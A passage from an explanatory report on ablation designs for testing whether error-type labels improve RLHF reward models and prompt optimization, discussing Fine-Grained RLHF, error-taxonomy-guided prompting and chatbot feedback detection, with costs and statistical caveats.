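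Shuffling the error types is useful because deleting them can change more than the information they provide. In Fine-Grained RLHF, deleting them could also reduce the number of reward models. Shuffling keeps that number the same but makes many of the labels wrong. Comparing the first three versions helps explain the result.

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Full labels beat both no types and shuffled types | Correct types help |
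| Full labels and no types are equally good, and shuffled types are worse | The method uses the types, but correct ones add nothing to the rest of the label |
| Full labels and shuffled types are equally good, and no types is worse | Extra labels or reward models help, even if the types are wrong |
| All three are equally good | The types add nothing, or the method ignores them |

Here, "equally good" has to mean that any remaining difference is too small to matter. Failing to find a difference in a small sample doesn't show that.

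Shuffling the type labels is a weak test when one type is much more common than the others. In QA-FEEDBACK, 76% of the highlighted spans are irrelevance errors and 24% are factual errors. After random shuffling, $0.76^2 + 0.24^2$, or about 64%, of the spans would still have their original type. Even swapping every factual label with an irrelevance label would change only 48% of the spans. A longer and more balanced list of error types would make the test stronger.

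Explanations can also reveal the information that the researchers have removed, so the types should be tested without explanations too. This requires a sixth version with neither types nor explanations. Comparing it with the version that lacks only explanations would show whether types help when annotators don't explain the errors.

A full factorial design would train a model on every combination of components. Five components that are each present or absent give $2^5 = 32$ combinations, or 96 runs if each is trained three times. Including shuffled types raises this to 48 combinations and 144 runs. The five versions above need only 15 runs, or 18 with the sixth. This smaller design would miss most interactions between components, but it would cover the one between types and explanations, which the summarization experiments suggest is important.

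Judging the results could cost more than collecting the labels. Comparing each of the four altered versions with the full version 1,200 times would take 4,800 comparisons, or about 560 hours at 419 seconds each. At the $16.50 an hour that Wu and colleagues paid, that would cost about $9,200, compared with about $5,500 for their error labels. Shorter answers would take less time to compare.

Having to name the type of each error might make annotators read more carefully and notice faults they would otherwise miss. Deleting the labels afterwards can't show this effect, but researchers could test for it by having a separate group mark errors without naming them.

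### Two tests without training on the types

Two other experiments removed a list of error or feedback types from a prompt. *Error Taxonomy-Guided Prompt Optimization* (Singh, Yadav and Blanco, 2026) uses such a list to improve a model's instructions without changing its weights. GPT-4.1-mini attempts a set of problems five times, and GPT-4.1 sorts the failed attempts into types. For each of the ten most common types, GPT-4.1 writes advice to add to the instructions, with a wrong and a correct example.

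To test the list, Singh and colleagues skipped the sorting and had GPT-4.1 write its advice from ten failed attempts. They measured accuracy on competition mathematics (AIME) and logic problems (FOLIO).

| Instructions | AIME | FOLIO |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.35% | 72.50% |
| Advice from ten failed attempts | 53.39% | 77.13% |
| Advice from the list of error types | 53.72% | 79.53% |

The list made little difference in mathematics but added 2.4 points in logic. Most of the improvement over the original instructions came without it. The two versions also used different amounts of evidence, because the list drew on all the failed attempts. Judging by the original accuracy, there were about 210 failures in mathematics and 140 in logic, so the version without the list used less than a tenth of them. A better test would give GPT-4.1 the same failures with and without their error types.

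In 2024, Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked Mixtral 8x7B to find user feedback in real chatbot conversations, with and without definitions of five types of feedback, such as repeating a request, correcting a mistake or thanking the chatbot. They compared its results with 101 cases that one of the researchers had marked by hand. With the definitions, the model found 134 passages, of which 58 were correct. Without them, it found 693, none of which were correct, and it often marked a user's original request, which can't be feedback because the chatbot hasn't answered yet.

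This is a large effect, but the two prompts differed in other ways. The prompt without types asked for any text that showed how satisfied the user was, along with a rating from 1 to 5. The definitions in the other prompt also explained what counts as feedback and gave examples. That explanation may have helped more than the five separate types did. A prompt that kept the examples but called all of them "feedback" would test this.

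A third prompt kept only two types, repeated requests and positive feedback, but the shorter list did not make the task easier. Of the passages the model found for repeated requests, 43% were real feedback, the same share as for all feedback when the prompt listed five types. The model also used types that were not in the prompt, such as "Asking for Assistance".

### Other reasons to collect error types

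Even if error types don't improve the average answer, developers can use them to decide what to fix, as Sachdeva and colleagues did when they chose to work on completeness. Developers can also use them to check whether a fix worked. After Singh and colleagues added the advice to the instructions, failures became less common in all but one of the types they counted. They measured this on the same problems the errors came from, so the decline may be smaller on new problems.

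Diagnosing a model's errors takes far fewer labels than training the model. If 20% of answers contain a certain error, a random sample of about 400 is enough to estimate that share to within four percentage points. A developer could have annotators mark where errors occur throughout the training data but name their types only in a sample. This works only if annotators apply the types consistently, and CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators did not.

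Developers need error types labeled throughout the training data if they want to adjust the balance between those types, as Wu and colleagues did by changing the weight of one reward. An average preference score can miss the benefit of this adjustment, because the preferences of people who want short answers and people who want long ones may cancel out. A fairer test would ask each group to compare a version of the model adjusted for that group with a single version meant for everyone.
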